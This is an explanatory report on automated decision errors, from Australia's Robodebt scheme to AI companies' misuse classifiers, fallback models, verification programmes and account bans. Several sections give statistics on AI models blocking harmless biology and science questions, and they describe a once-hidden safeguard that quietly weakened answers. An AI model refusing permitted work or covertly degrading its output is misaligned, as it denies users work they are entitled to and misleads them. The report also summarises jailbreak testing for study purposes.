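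By January 2017, the media had reported many wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead, ministers defended it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry into the scheme, including whether averaging was legal.

Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who thought officials could use averages "as a last resort" if recipients did not supply information. The opinion cited no statute or court decision. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion but said that Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the figures. This was untrue, because the plan had always let recipients do so.

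The Ombudsman relied on explanations from the departments under review and decided not to question the scheme's legal authority in its April 2017 report. The report concluded that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information", although for people who had not responded, that information was often only an annual income total. Ministers then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The Ombudsman raised the legal issue again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded the office to leave it out of a follow-up report.

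The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later investigated six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the 2015 proposal, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It did not refer either case to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors could not have used key admissions from its investigation in a criminal trial.

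Another warning came in 2018, after Carney had left the tribunal and published an article criticising averaging. A tribunal member relied on the article in a ruling, which Human Services finally referred to Social Services. Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice, and in August the firm delivered a draft advising that the method was not permissible. Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it, and the scheme continued for more than a year.

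### How the courts ended it

Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish a debt because the recipient's income had varied from fortnight to fortnight. Human Services could defend the method and get a ruling on it, or recalculate the debt as zero and hope the case would end. It chose to recalculate, but also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers.

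In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that an average could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had reported. On 19 November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged tax data. On 27 November, as part of the government's settlement of the second case, *Amato*, the court declared that such data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

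The court order in *Amato* rested on the same basic objection that tribunal members had been raising since 2016, but the order was public. By then the government was also facing a class action, filed on the day of the November announcement.

### Refunds and compensation

In May 2020, the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim that it had unjustly enriched itself. The government agreed to refund or cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, which Carney says totalled $1.751 billion. The Commission put the refunds at $746 million for about 381,000 people, and Justice Beach's figures are slightly higher. Carney also gives a much larger count of 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. The counts may differ because some people who received a Robodebt letter then supplied income details from which their debts were calculated, and the court did not count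 those debts as unlawful.

The class action first settled for about $112 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. This money was on top of the refunds and went only to people from whom the government had collected money. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two claimants sought to appeal against the settlement so they could allege misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and that they knew of or disregarded the likely harm.

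The parties agreed to a further settlement in September 2025, and Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The government must pay up to $548.5 million, made up of $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million to run the payment scheme. A litigation funder receives $35 million of the compensation. No court ruled on the misfeasance claim, although Beach thought it was stronger for the period after the start of 2017.

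Under the settlement, most people can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The fixed payment is $1,750 for those who repaid money they did not owe. People who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get $1,000 if they show that the debt claim caused them loss. An individual assessment can lead to a higher payment, including up to $50,000 for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

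About 125,000 people registered for a share of the new settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The first settlement had not required registration. One objector argued that many vulnerable people would not realise they had to register, much the same problem that had produced the original debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments should run from October 2026 to March 2027 and individual payments should start in mid-2028, almost nine years after *Amato*.

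### What Australia has changed since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. This would include a clear route to review, plain-language explanations of how each system works, and a way for independent experts to examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also suggested a body with power to monitor and audit these systems. It recommended that officials generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, and that a new tribunal publish first-tier welfare rulings of wider legal or policy importance. Other recommendations would require departments to bring such rulings to senior officials' attention and to help the Ombudsman with investigations.

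The government accepted 56 of the recommendations, some only in principle. A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024 and had published 5,146 decisions by September 2025, according to Robbie (2025). That total covers many kinds of case, so it does not show whether the tribunal now publishes all its important welfare rulings. The anti-corruption commission reported that the government had also carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and dealings with the Ombudsman.

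Progress on automated decisions has been slower. The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation on a legal framework from November 2024 to January 2025 (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In 2026, the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing the framework (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*), but parliament has not enacted one.

Some narrower rules exist. Federal drafting guidance from March 2026 says that a computer system can make administrative decisions under legislation only if that legislation expressly authorises it to (Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026)). This would make it harder to introduce automation without parliament noticing, but parliament could still authorise a bad system. From 10 December 2026, companies must also state in their privacy policies what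 kinds of personal information their automated systems use and what types of decisions those systems make, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). Such a general statement would not tell a person why a system had refused them.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would go further. The bill, which has not become law, would require federal agencies to assess the risks of significant automated decisions, explain them to the people affected and keep humans accountable for them. It would also generally prevent agencies from automating decisions that call for discretion, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

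The government is extending automation to other services. In August 2026, parliament passed a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. The bill drew comparisons with Robodebt (Weisenberger 2026, *Robodebt encore?*). Before the vote, Santow and Sacher (2026) criticised it for allowing automated decisions with few safeguards. They wanted it to specify which decisions were safe to automate and to provide effective oversight and review.

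Carney judges that the reforms have restored adequate ways for individuals to challenge a decision, but do much less to prevent or correct a fault that affects everyone. Publishing tribunal rulings should make it harder for a department to ignore them quietly. But someone still has to discover the fault and bring the first case, and by then the system may have made thousands of decisions.

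## How do automated systems decide who may use powerful AI?

The software in Michigan and Australia compared records of money that people had already earned. AI companies more often have to guess what someone will do next, based on the text of a request, past requests, or an applicant's identity and line of work.

They can do this at any moment because they host their most capable models and let people use them over the internet. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) point out that a company hosting a model can monitor its use, revoke access and update the safeguards, but loses those powers over any copy that someone downloads. Toh and Jain want independent bodies to certify which models need restricted access. Developers currently decide this themselves, which is fast but lacks independent verification.

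The companies defend their controls by pointing to the damage that a few users could do. Anthropic offers one underlying model as Mythos 5 for vetted users and as Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, for everyone else. In June 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere. Both assessments are Anthropic's own. The company also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

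### How a classifier draws the line

Anthropic builds its biology classifier from a written "constitution", a set of rules about which content to block and which to allow. Its staff use the rules to develop training data, then train and test the classifier. People write the rules, but nobody reads a request before the classifier blocks it.

An auditor could follow MiDAS's logic trees from a claimant's answer to the finding of fraud. A classifier, by contrast, generalises from its training examples to requests nobody anticipated, so an auditor can learn from the constitution what Anthropic wanted, but not fully why the classifier stopped a particular request.

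A classifier of this kind usually scores how likely each request is to be harmful, and the company chooses the score at which blocking starts. Anthropic explained in June 2026 that some cybersecurity requests are clearly harmful, such as building a chain of software exploits. Others are ambiguous, such as finding vulnerabilities, because both defenders and attackers do this. The classifiers block both kinds, as well as some requests that Anthropic believes are probably benign, which it calls the "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

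The margin catches harmful requests that look innocent. It also means that someone who gets slightly past a classifier will often reach only low-risk material.

A simple calculation shows why a careful company might block requests it thinks are harmless. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of answering a harmful request, and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

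*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If answering a harmful request is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the company should block any request with more than a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful. (The formula and figures are illustrations, not Anthropic's.) A classifier set at that level could work as intended and still block mostly harmless requests. The reversal of 70 per cent of unappealed fraud findings in Michigan was a sign that the system had failed, but a similar share of harmless requests among those a classifier blocks might be a deliberate choice.

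Whether the choice is good depends on the company's estimates of *H* and *B*, and the two harms fall on different people. Strangers suffer if an attacker gets help, while legitimate users lose time when the classifier stops them. The lost time is small for someone who asks one biology question a year and large for a malware analyst, whose ordinary work repeatedly triggers the classifier.

Classifiers are only one layer of defence. Anthropic also trains its models to decline dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. OpenAI likewise distinguishes system-level controls, which can block, slow or reroute a request, from refusals, where the model responds but declines to help. A user who wants to contest a decision may need to know which of these happened, because changing a classifier will not fix a refusal the model learned in training.

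### What happens to a blocked request

Anthropic blocks a large fraction of requests for its AI model Fable 5.1 to help design drug molecules. Its classifiers check the user's message and everything else the model reads, including files, search results, content from connected services and saved memory. A paper attached by a chemist could therefore trigger a block even if the chemist's own message would not.

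If a classifier fires, fallback sends the request to one of Anthropic's Opus models, currently Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. A label on the answer shows which model produced it. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the chemist switches back. Switching back may trigger the same classifier again because the original request is still in the conversation. Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse the request.

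All of this is automatic. Reporting a mistaken block does not get Fable to answer the original request. Users can turn off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation, and they can revise the message or send it to a weaker model.

Developers who build Fable into their own software have to set up fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the standard web code for success, and a separate field gives the reason the model stopped. A program that checks only that code could miss the refusal.

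The chemist may also have to pay for the blocked request. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it stops before the model has produced any output, and charges separately for the answer from Opus. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests stopped at that stage. Anthropic says it charges to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and it does so in the categories where it says false positives are rarest. This limits the unfairness, but a legitimate user whom the classifier wrongly stops still pays.

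Fallback makes a mistaken block less harmful because the user still gets an answer. In the calculation above, it reduces *B* and so lowers the probability at which blocking becomes worthwhile. A company that offers fallback can therefore justify blocking more harmless requests than one that refuses outright. This justification is weaker when the less capable model cannot do the task.

Besides cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic's classifiers cover distillation, in which someone uses a model's output to train a rival model. They also cover a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure for training across many computers. Blocking distillation protects Anthropic's business as well as any public interest in safety, so the comparison with seizing spoiled food is less convincing for distillation than for bioweapons.

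### The August 2026 biology update

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. It knew this would stop many legitimate users, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that harmful and beneficial work are often hard to tell apart. Scientists who make live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The researchers who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, first isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. People with harmful aims can disguise their work as ordinary research like this.

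Anthropic says that without a very broad classifier, it would have had to hold the model back for weeks or months. It chose to release the model and refine the classifier afterwards. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail and took comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends).

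Anthropic announced the new version on 7 August. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent across its products. This implies that Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer most of the requests that the launch classifier had blocked two months earlier. But the figure measures how often the classifier fired, not how often it was right. The remaining 15 per cent could still include many harmless requests, and the company accepts that some false positives will continue.

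Students, clinicians and people asking everyday health questions benefited most. Fable interpreted laboratory results, explained symptoms and helped with clinical tasks more often than before. It still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Better rules helped most when the subject of a request showed that it was harmless. They helped much less when researchers' legitimate work resembled dangerous work, and Anthropic promised those researchers a separate route based on vetting.

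### The November 2026 release pause

In November Anthropic took the option it had rejected for Fable 5. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of someone using AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. He announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable kind, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", in the passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic had also delayed full use of one frontier model by its own staff while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

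It is unclear from the passage whether the classifiers were letting too much through or blocking too much. Widening the safety margin can make up for some imprecision, but it makes the model less useful and cannot stop every bypass. The decision suggests that Anthropic no longer thought a broad classifier was always enough to justify an early release.

A general pause in public access to new models applies equally to all members of the public, so none of them has an individual refusal to contest. But if vetted users can still get new models during the pause, admission to a verification programme becomes more valuable, and a mistaken refusal does more harm.

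### Why companies vet people as well as requests

A request to test a server's defences can read the same whether or not the writer has the owner's permission. OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse covers dual-use activities carried out with malicious intent or without proper authorisation, but the text of a request often shows neither the writer's intent nor whether they are authorised. MiDAS similarly misjudged intent when it treated honest mistakes as fraud. Verification programmes try to provide the missing evidence by checking who is asking and why.

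Anthropic and OpenAI both divide their cybersecurity programmes into tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | stronger login security by 15 December 2026 |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | organisations only | stricter requirements than Defense Access |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | organisations only | in-depth review with the US government |
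| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | individuals, businesses and governments | individuals need a hardware security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | businesses only | separate approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model |

Vetted users often get the same model as everyone else with different filters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the latest Fable and Mythos versions share one underlying model, and gives a rough measure of the filters' effect: on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards made little difference across a broad mix of scientific tasks, but a virologist, whose daily work falls in the blocked area, would lose much more than the average suggests.

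### Anthropic's programmes

All users of Anthropic's general models can review code for security flaws, patch known problems and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. But the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or attempts to confirm that an exploit works. In October 2026, the company expanded its programme for people who do such work, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

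An applicant describes their security work, gives details for an identity check and attests to having the security controls that the desired tier requires. Anthropic places the applicant in the highest tier that the information supports. It aims to send a decision, or a request for more information, within seven business days, which suggests that people read at least some of the applications. People certainly read applications for the Specialized Access tier, because Anthropic and the US government together review every organisation in depth. Members of Project Glasswing, an earlier scheme for selected partners, move to this tier without new approval for current models.

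Anthropic gives five kinds of reason why an organisation might not qualify:

- its main business is not defensive security;
- Anthropic cannot confirm who it is or what it does;
- its legal environment creates a risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel it to hand over access;
- it primarily serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which calls for more caution;
- it does not meet the higher requirements of the tier it wants.

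Applicants can address some of these reasons. A small firm can supply better proof of its identity or install stronger security, but it cannot change the laws of the country where it operates. The reasons are also broad factors with no pass mark, so an organisation could read the whole list and still not know which one applied to it. At the highest tier, a refusal may reflect the government's view as well as Anthropic's, which makes it harder to treat as a purely private decision.

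Approval covers work on an organisation's own code and systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for its customers must apply again for each service, and may give those customers finished work but not access to the model. Anthropic was not yet considering applications for products that customers operate themselves. It reserves the power to "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant" and attaches no conditions to that power, so a firm that has built its services around the model depends heavily on how Anthropic exercises it.

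The identity check is a separate and mostly automatic step. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a contractor called Persona examines a government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. The check usually takes under five minutes, and users get several attempts. Anthropic reports that better lighting or a different document fixes most failures. Someone who runs out of attempts can submit a form, and staff will review the case.

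Similarly, the Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work. The program followed a promise Anthropic made in August to researchers whom the classifier update had not helped.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of Daybreak, a suite of security products. OpenAI argues that asking users for identification and evidence of a professional purpose, combined with its other safeguards, reduces the risk of misuse enough to give more defenders access to riskier capabilities. It does not expect vetting to prevent all misuse.

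Daybreak Blue is for work such as malware analysis, responding to break-ins and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. OpenAI reviews each application and considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor is about usefulness rather than danger, so OpenAI could turn down an honest applicant without suspecting them of anything. Paying for a commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

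Individuals cannot apply for Red, and Blue alone does not reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. So an independent researcher can pass every check and still face the ordinary safeguards on those models, while a colleague at an approved company does not. Organisations are probably easier to verify and hold responsible, but the rule excludes all independent researchers, however trustworthy they are.

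Approval also takes effect only once someone turns on the reduced refusals. In an organisation, an administrator must first enable access for particular users or projects. If an approved user is still blocked, the cause may therefore be a setting rather than a judgement about their work.

The identity check for individuals includes a government identity document, customer checks like those banks use, and other signals such as the condition of the applicant's device (Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*). Persona runs the check, but OpenAI decides on trust and access. This division would explain how the researcher in the 2026 forum thread could pass Persona's check and still be refused. Persona can confirm that a face matches a document, but OpenAI may refuse the applicant for unrelated reasons.

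Since 1 October 2026, individuals have also needed a paid plan, OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting and a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 industry standard. The key stores a login credential that nobody can copy to another device, which makes it much harder for a criminal to take over a vetted account. The identity check doesn't protect against this danger, since an honest researcher can have a password stolen.

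OpenAI warns that members can lose their approval if they turn off the security setting or no longer have a qualifying key. They keep their ordinary ChatGPT account and get a notice telling them which requirement changed. To regain approval, they have to fix the problem and verify their identity again, with no guarantee of success. This notice is far more useful than the message to the forum researcher because it identifies something the person can fix.

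OpenAI has also withdrawn access because of its own mistake. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, it removed Blue access from the affected individual accounts, apologised and invited their owners to reapply under the current rules. Some owners may never have been eligible, but those who had qualified had to prove it again, and OpenAI did not promise to restore their access.

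In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers less restricted services to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's governance, biosafety and security controls. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause considerable friction for some researchers doing beneficial work, but scientists without an institution cannot join the programme.

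### Account bans

A ban ends everything a person used the account for, including work that no classifier would block. A classifier blocks content based on the content itself, whereas a company bans someone based on a conclusion about the account or the person behind it.

Anthropic's listed grounds for a ban include repeated policy violations, sign-ups from unsupported locations, breaches of its terms of service, and use by people under 18. A document can often establish a person's age or location, but a finding of repeated violations may depend on what the person was trying to do, which makes it more like Michigan's findings of fraud.

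The signals for such a finding come from monitoring over time. Anthropic keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for safety. In the Cyber Verification Program, it uses retained data to look for harmful activity and identify bad actors. Software raises the flags, and the programme requires humans to review them by default. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support that review, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations it has already exempted from data retention.

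Human review matters here because, with the safety margin, a flag may mean only that a request fell in a band Anthropic considers probably benign. If such flags counted towards a record of repeated violations, a security researcher could build up a bad record through legitimate work. A reviewer who only counted the flags would repeat the classifier's mistakes, whereas reading the requests could show that the work was legitimate.

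## How often are these decisions wrong?

The chance that a flag is right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of users or requests that are harmful. Suppose a company has one million users and 100 of them are dangerous. Its check catches 95 per cent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The check flags 95 dangerous users and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is right.

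If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of dangerous users the check catches and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

When dangerous users are this rare, reducing the false positive rate changes the result far more than catching the last five of them would.

| Harmful users per million | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
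|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

A company that banned everyone flagged in the first row would ban about 105 innocent people for each dangerous one. The check in the second row is 100 times more precise, but a ban would still be wrong about half the time. The third row is closer to the problem of fake accounts, which can be common enough that even a mediocre check is mostly right. Software that is a reasonable basis for removing spammers can therefore be a very poor one for identifying would-be bioweapon makers.

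A flag that is probably wrong can still justify fallback, but it is a weak basis for a ban, which harms an innocent person far more. A second check can help, but it has to use new evidence. Suppose reviewers read the flagged accounts in the first row, confirm 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirm 1 per cent of the innocent ones. The confirmed flags would then cover about 90 dangerous users and 100 innocent ones. Reviewers who see only the flag will be much less accurate.

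### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic publishes counts of bans, appeals and successful appeals every six months. For January to June 2026, it reported 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans (Anthropic, 2026). The series goes back to the second half of 2024, when it reported 1.1 million bans (Anthropic, 2025).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Overturn rate | Overturned as share of all bans |
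|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The percentages are approximate because Anthropic rounds its counts, and some appeals probably concern bans from an earlier period.

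The last column counts only bans overturned on appeal, which made up fewer than 0.4 per cent of bans in early 2026. Some of the remaining bans may also have been wrong. Michigan reversed about 70 per cent of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

Another approach is to apply the overturn rate to every ban. If 10.6 per cent of all 11.4 million bans were wrong, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months, compared with the 42,000 it restored. This estimate isn't reliable either, because the people who choose to appeal may not be typical of everyone banned. Someone who knows they did nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than a spammer does, which would make 1.2 million too high. But some innocent people never see the notice or move to a competitor instead of appealing, and reviewers can uphold wrongful bans, so the true number could also be higher.

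Fake accounts make the share of all bans that were reversed look especially reassuring. Many of the 11.4 million banned accounts were probably fake or automated, although Anthropic does not say how many. If, for illustration, 10 million were and none of their operators won an appeal, the 42,000 reversals would be 3 per cent of the bans on real people, about eight times the figure in the table.

Anthropic also does not separate its bans by reason, so a security researcher banned over suspected hacking is counted in the same total as a spam network. If 10,000 bans were for suspected hacking and half were wrong, the 5,000 mistakes would be 0.04 per cent of all bans, so even a very unreliable process for suspected hackers could leave the overall figures almost unchanged. The counts leave out blocked requests and rejected applications to verification programmes.

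A low overturn rate could mean that bans are accurate, that reviewers rarely change a decision, or that notices are so vague that innocent people cannot say anything useful in reply. A reversal can also rest on information that Anthropic did not have when it imposed the ban, and the Supreme Court raised the same caution in *Mathews*. Reviewing a random sample of unappealed bans would give a better estimate of how often bans are wrong, since the sample would not depend on who chose to complain.

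### Why did more appeals succeed in 2026?

Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. At the earlier overturn rate of 3.3 per cent, about 13,000 of the 398,000 appeals would have succeeded. The actual number was 29,000 higher, so the rise in bans alone cannot explain the rise in reversals, and Anthropic does not explain it in its report.

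One piece of evidence is a change in the grounds Anthropic lists for bans. Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy in its report on the first half of 2025. The next report (Anthropic, 2026) added its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. Enforcing these added rules can cause different mistakes, such as banning a traveller who appears to live in a country where Anthropic does not offer its products. But the longer list first appeared in a half-year when the overturn rate was still 3.3 per cent. Anthropic may have begun enforcing the regional rules much more heavily in 2026, but that is a guess.

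The share of bans that users appealed stayed at about 3.5 per cent as the number of bans rose. If almost all the extra bans had hit fake accounts whose operators did not care, that share should have fallen sharply. This suggests that the extra bans also hit many people who wanted their accounts back, unless the operators of fake accounts appeal in large numbers too.

Several explanations fit these totals. Anthropic's detection may have become less accurate, or a single faulty rule may have banned a large group of users whom staff later restored together. Reviewers may also have become more willing to admit mistakes. That would be an improvement in the appeals process, but it would mean that the earlier overturn rate of about 3 per cent understated the number of wrongful bans. Monthly figures for each ground for banning would help distinguish these explanations, because a single faulty rule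 would show up as a short spike.

### Fable 5's two fallback rates

There are two very different figures for how often Fable 5's safeguards interrupted people at launch. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, a rewrite of a Fast Company report, attributes a figure of about 0.05 per cent of queries to the company.

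Both figures can be right, because a session may contain many queries. If 5 per cent of sessions each had one blocked query, sessions would need to average 100 queries for 0.05 per cent of queries to be blocked. That is a lot for a conversation but not for a coding agent, which may call the model many times during one task. Anthropic said "less than" 5 per cent, so the true session rate could be lower. At 1 per cent, an average of 20 queries would be enough.

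They may also count different events. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that developers have to set up fallback themselves, so a count of fallbacks could leave out many of the developers' blocked requests.

Another possibility is that the smaller figure, 0.05 per cent, is a revised estimate for just one safeguard. That safeguard was hidden when Fable 5 launched, and it made the model's answers less useful when it detected work on building advanced language models. Anthropic estimated in the original system card that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations (discussed in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*). After an outcry, Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback. Developments Today reports the 0.05 per cent figure alongside a company statement that visible safeguards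 have to be broader than hidden ones. Anthropic gave much the same explanation specifically for the language-model safeguard (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). This reading of the figure is speculation, and the session figure is safer to use because Anthropic published it directly.

In the same statement, Anthropic said it had first chosen a hidden safeguard because it could target requests more narrowly, "with very few false positives". Users could not test this claim, because people who do not know they received a worse answer cannot report it. When the company made the safeguard visible, it told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Complaints would probably rise even if the error rate stayed the same, because people could now see the errors.

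### From a fallback rate to an error rate

A fallback rate includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it limits how high the false positive rate can be. If a company blocks 0.05 per cent of all queries and nearly all queries are harmless, it cannot be blocking much more than 0.05 per cent of the harmless ones. But most of its blocks could still be wrong, as in the first row of the base-rate table.

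Small error rates also add up for heavy users. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000, at random. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month then has a 63 per cent chance of at least one mistaken block that month. Real errors are not random, so some people will go months without a mistaken block while others will be wrongly blocked every day.

The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. When Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it described false positives as cases where a classifier fires on content outside its intended scope. Virology was within that scope, so blocking a virologist's legitimate request would not count as an error. A company using this definition could truthfully report a false positive rate of zero while blocking every virologist who used its model.

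### What outside testers found

Benchmark organisations triggered the safeguards when they tried to measure Fable 5's abilities in June 2026. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results. Artificial Analysis found that the model fell back on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long, complex tasks, reported refusals on about 35 per cent. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

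Vals AI scored the model twice, first letting the weaker Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions and then counting each refusal as a failure. The second method lowered the overall index score only slightly, from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent.

An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, comes closer to measuring false positives because every question in it was harmless. The tester took 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them (36 per cent), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

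| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36 per cent means little because it depends on which subjects the tester chose, and including more philosophy questions would have lowered it. The differences between subjects are more informative, but 15 questions per subject is a small sample, and the tester used the first 15 in each rather than a random selection. None of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics was blocked, but even if they were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent.

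The biology result also reflects the deliberately broad classifier Anthropic used at launch, and it was soon out of date. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that when its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" in launch week, the question was sent to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered it normally. Developments Today lists complaints about blocks on résumé editing, shopping lists and genetic data from sheep. These anecdotes show that odd errors happened, but not how often.

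### Missed attacks and false alarms

Anthropic has published more precise figures on how well its safeguards resist attack than on how often they block harmless requests. At launch, it reported that an outside partner had tried harmful single-message cybersecurity requests, with and without 30 publicly known techniques for getting around safeguards, and that Fable 5 had complied with none. A bug bounty, which pays people to find flaws, found no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

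When Anthropic redeployed the model on 1 July, it said that in over 99 per cent of cases its new classifier blocked a technique Amazon researchers had reported. It gave no figure for the rise in mistaken blocks on coding and debugging requests. It later announced an 85 per cent cut in biology fallbacks without giving the starting rate, so readers cannot work out how many remained.

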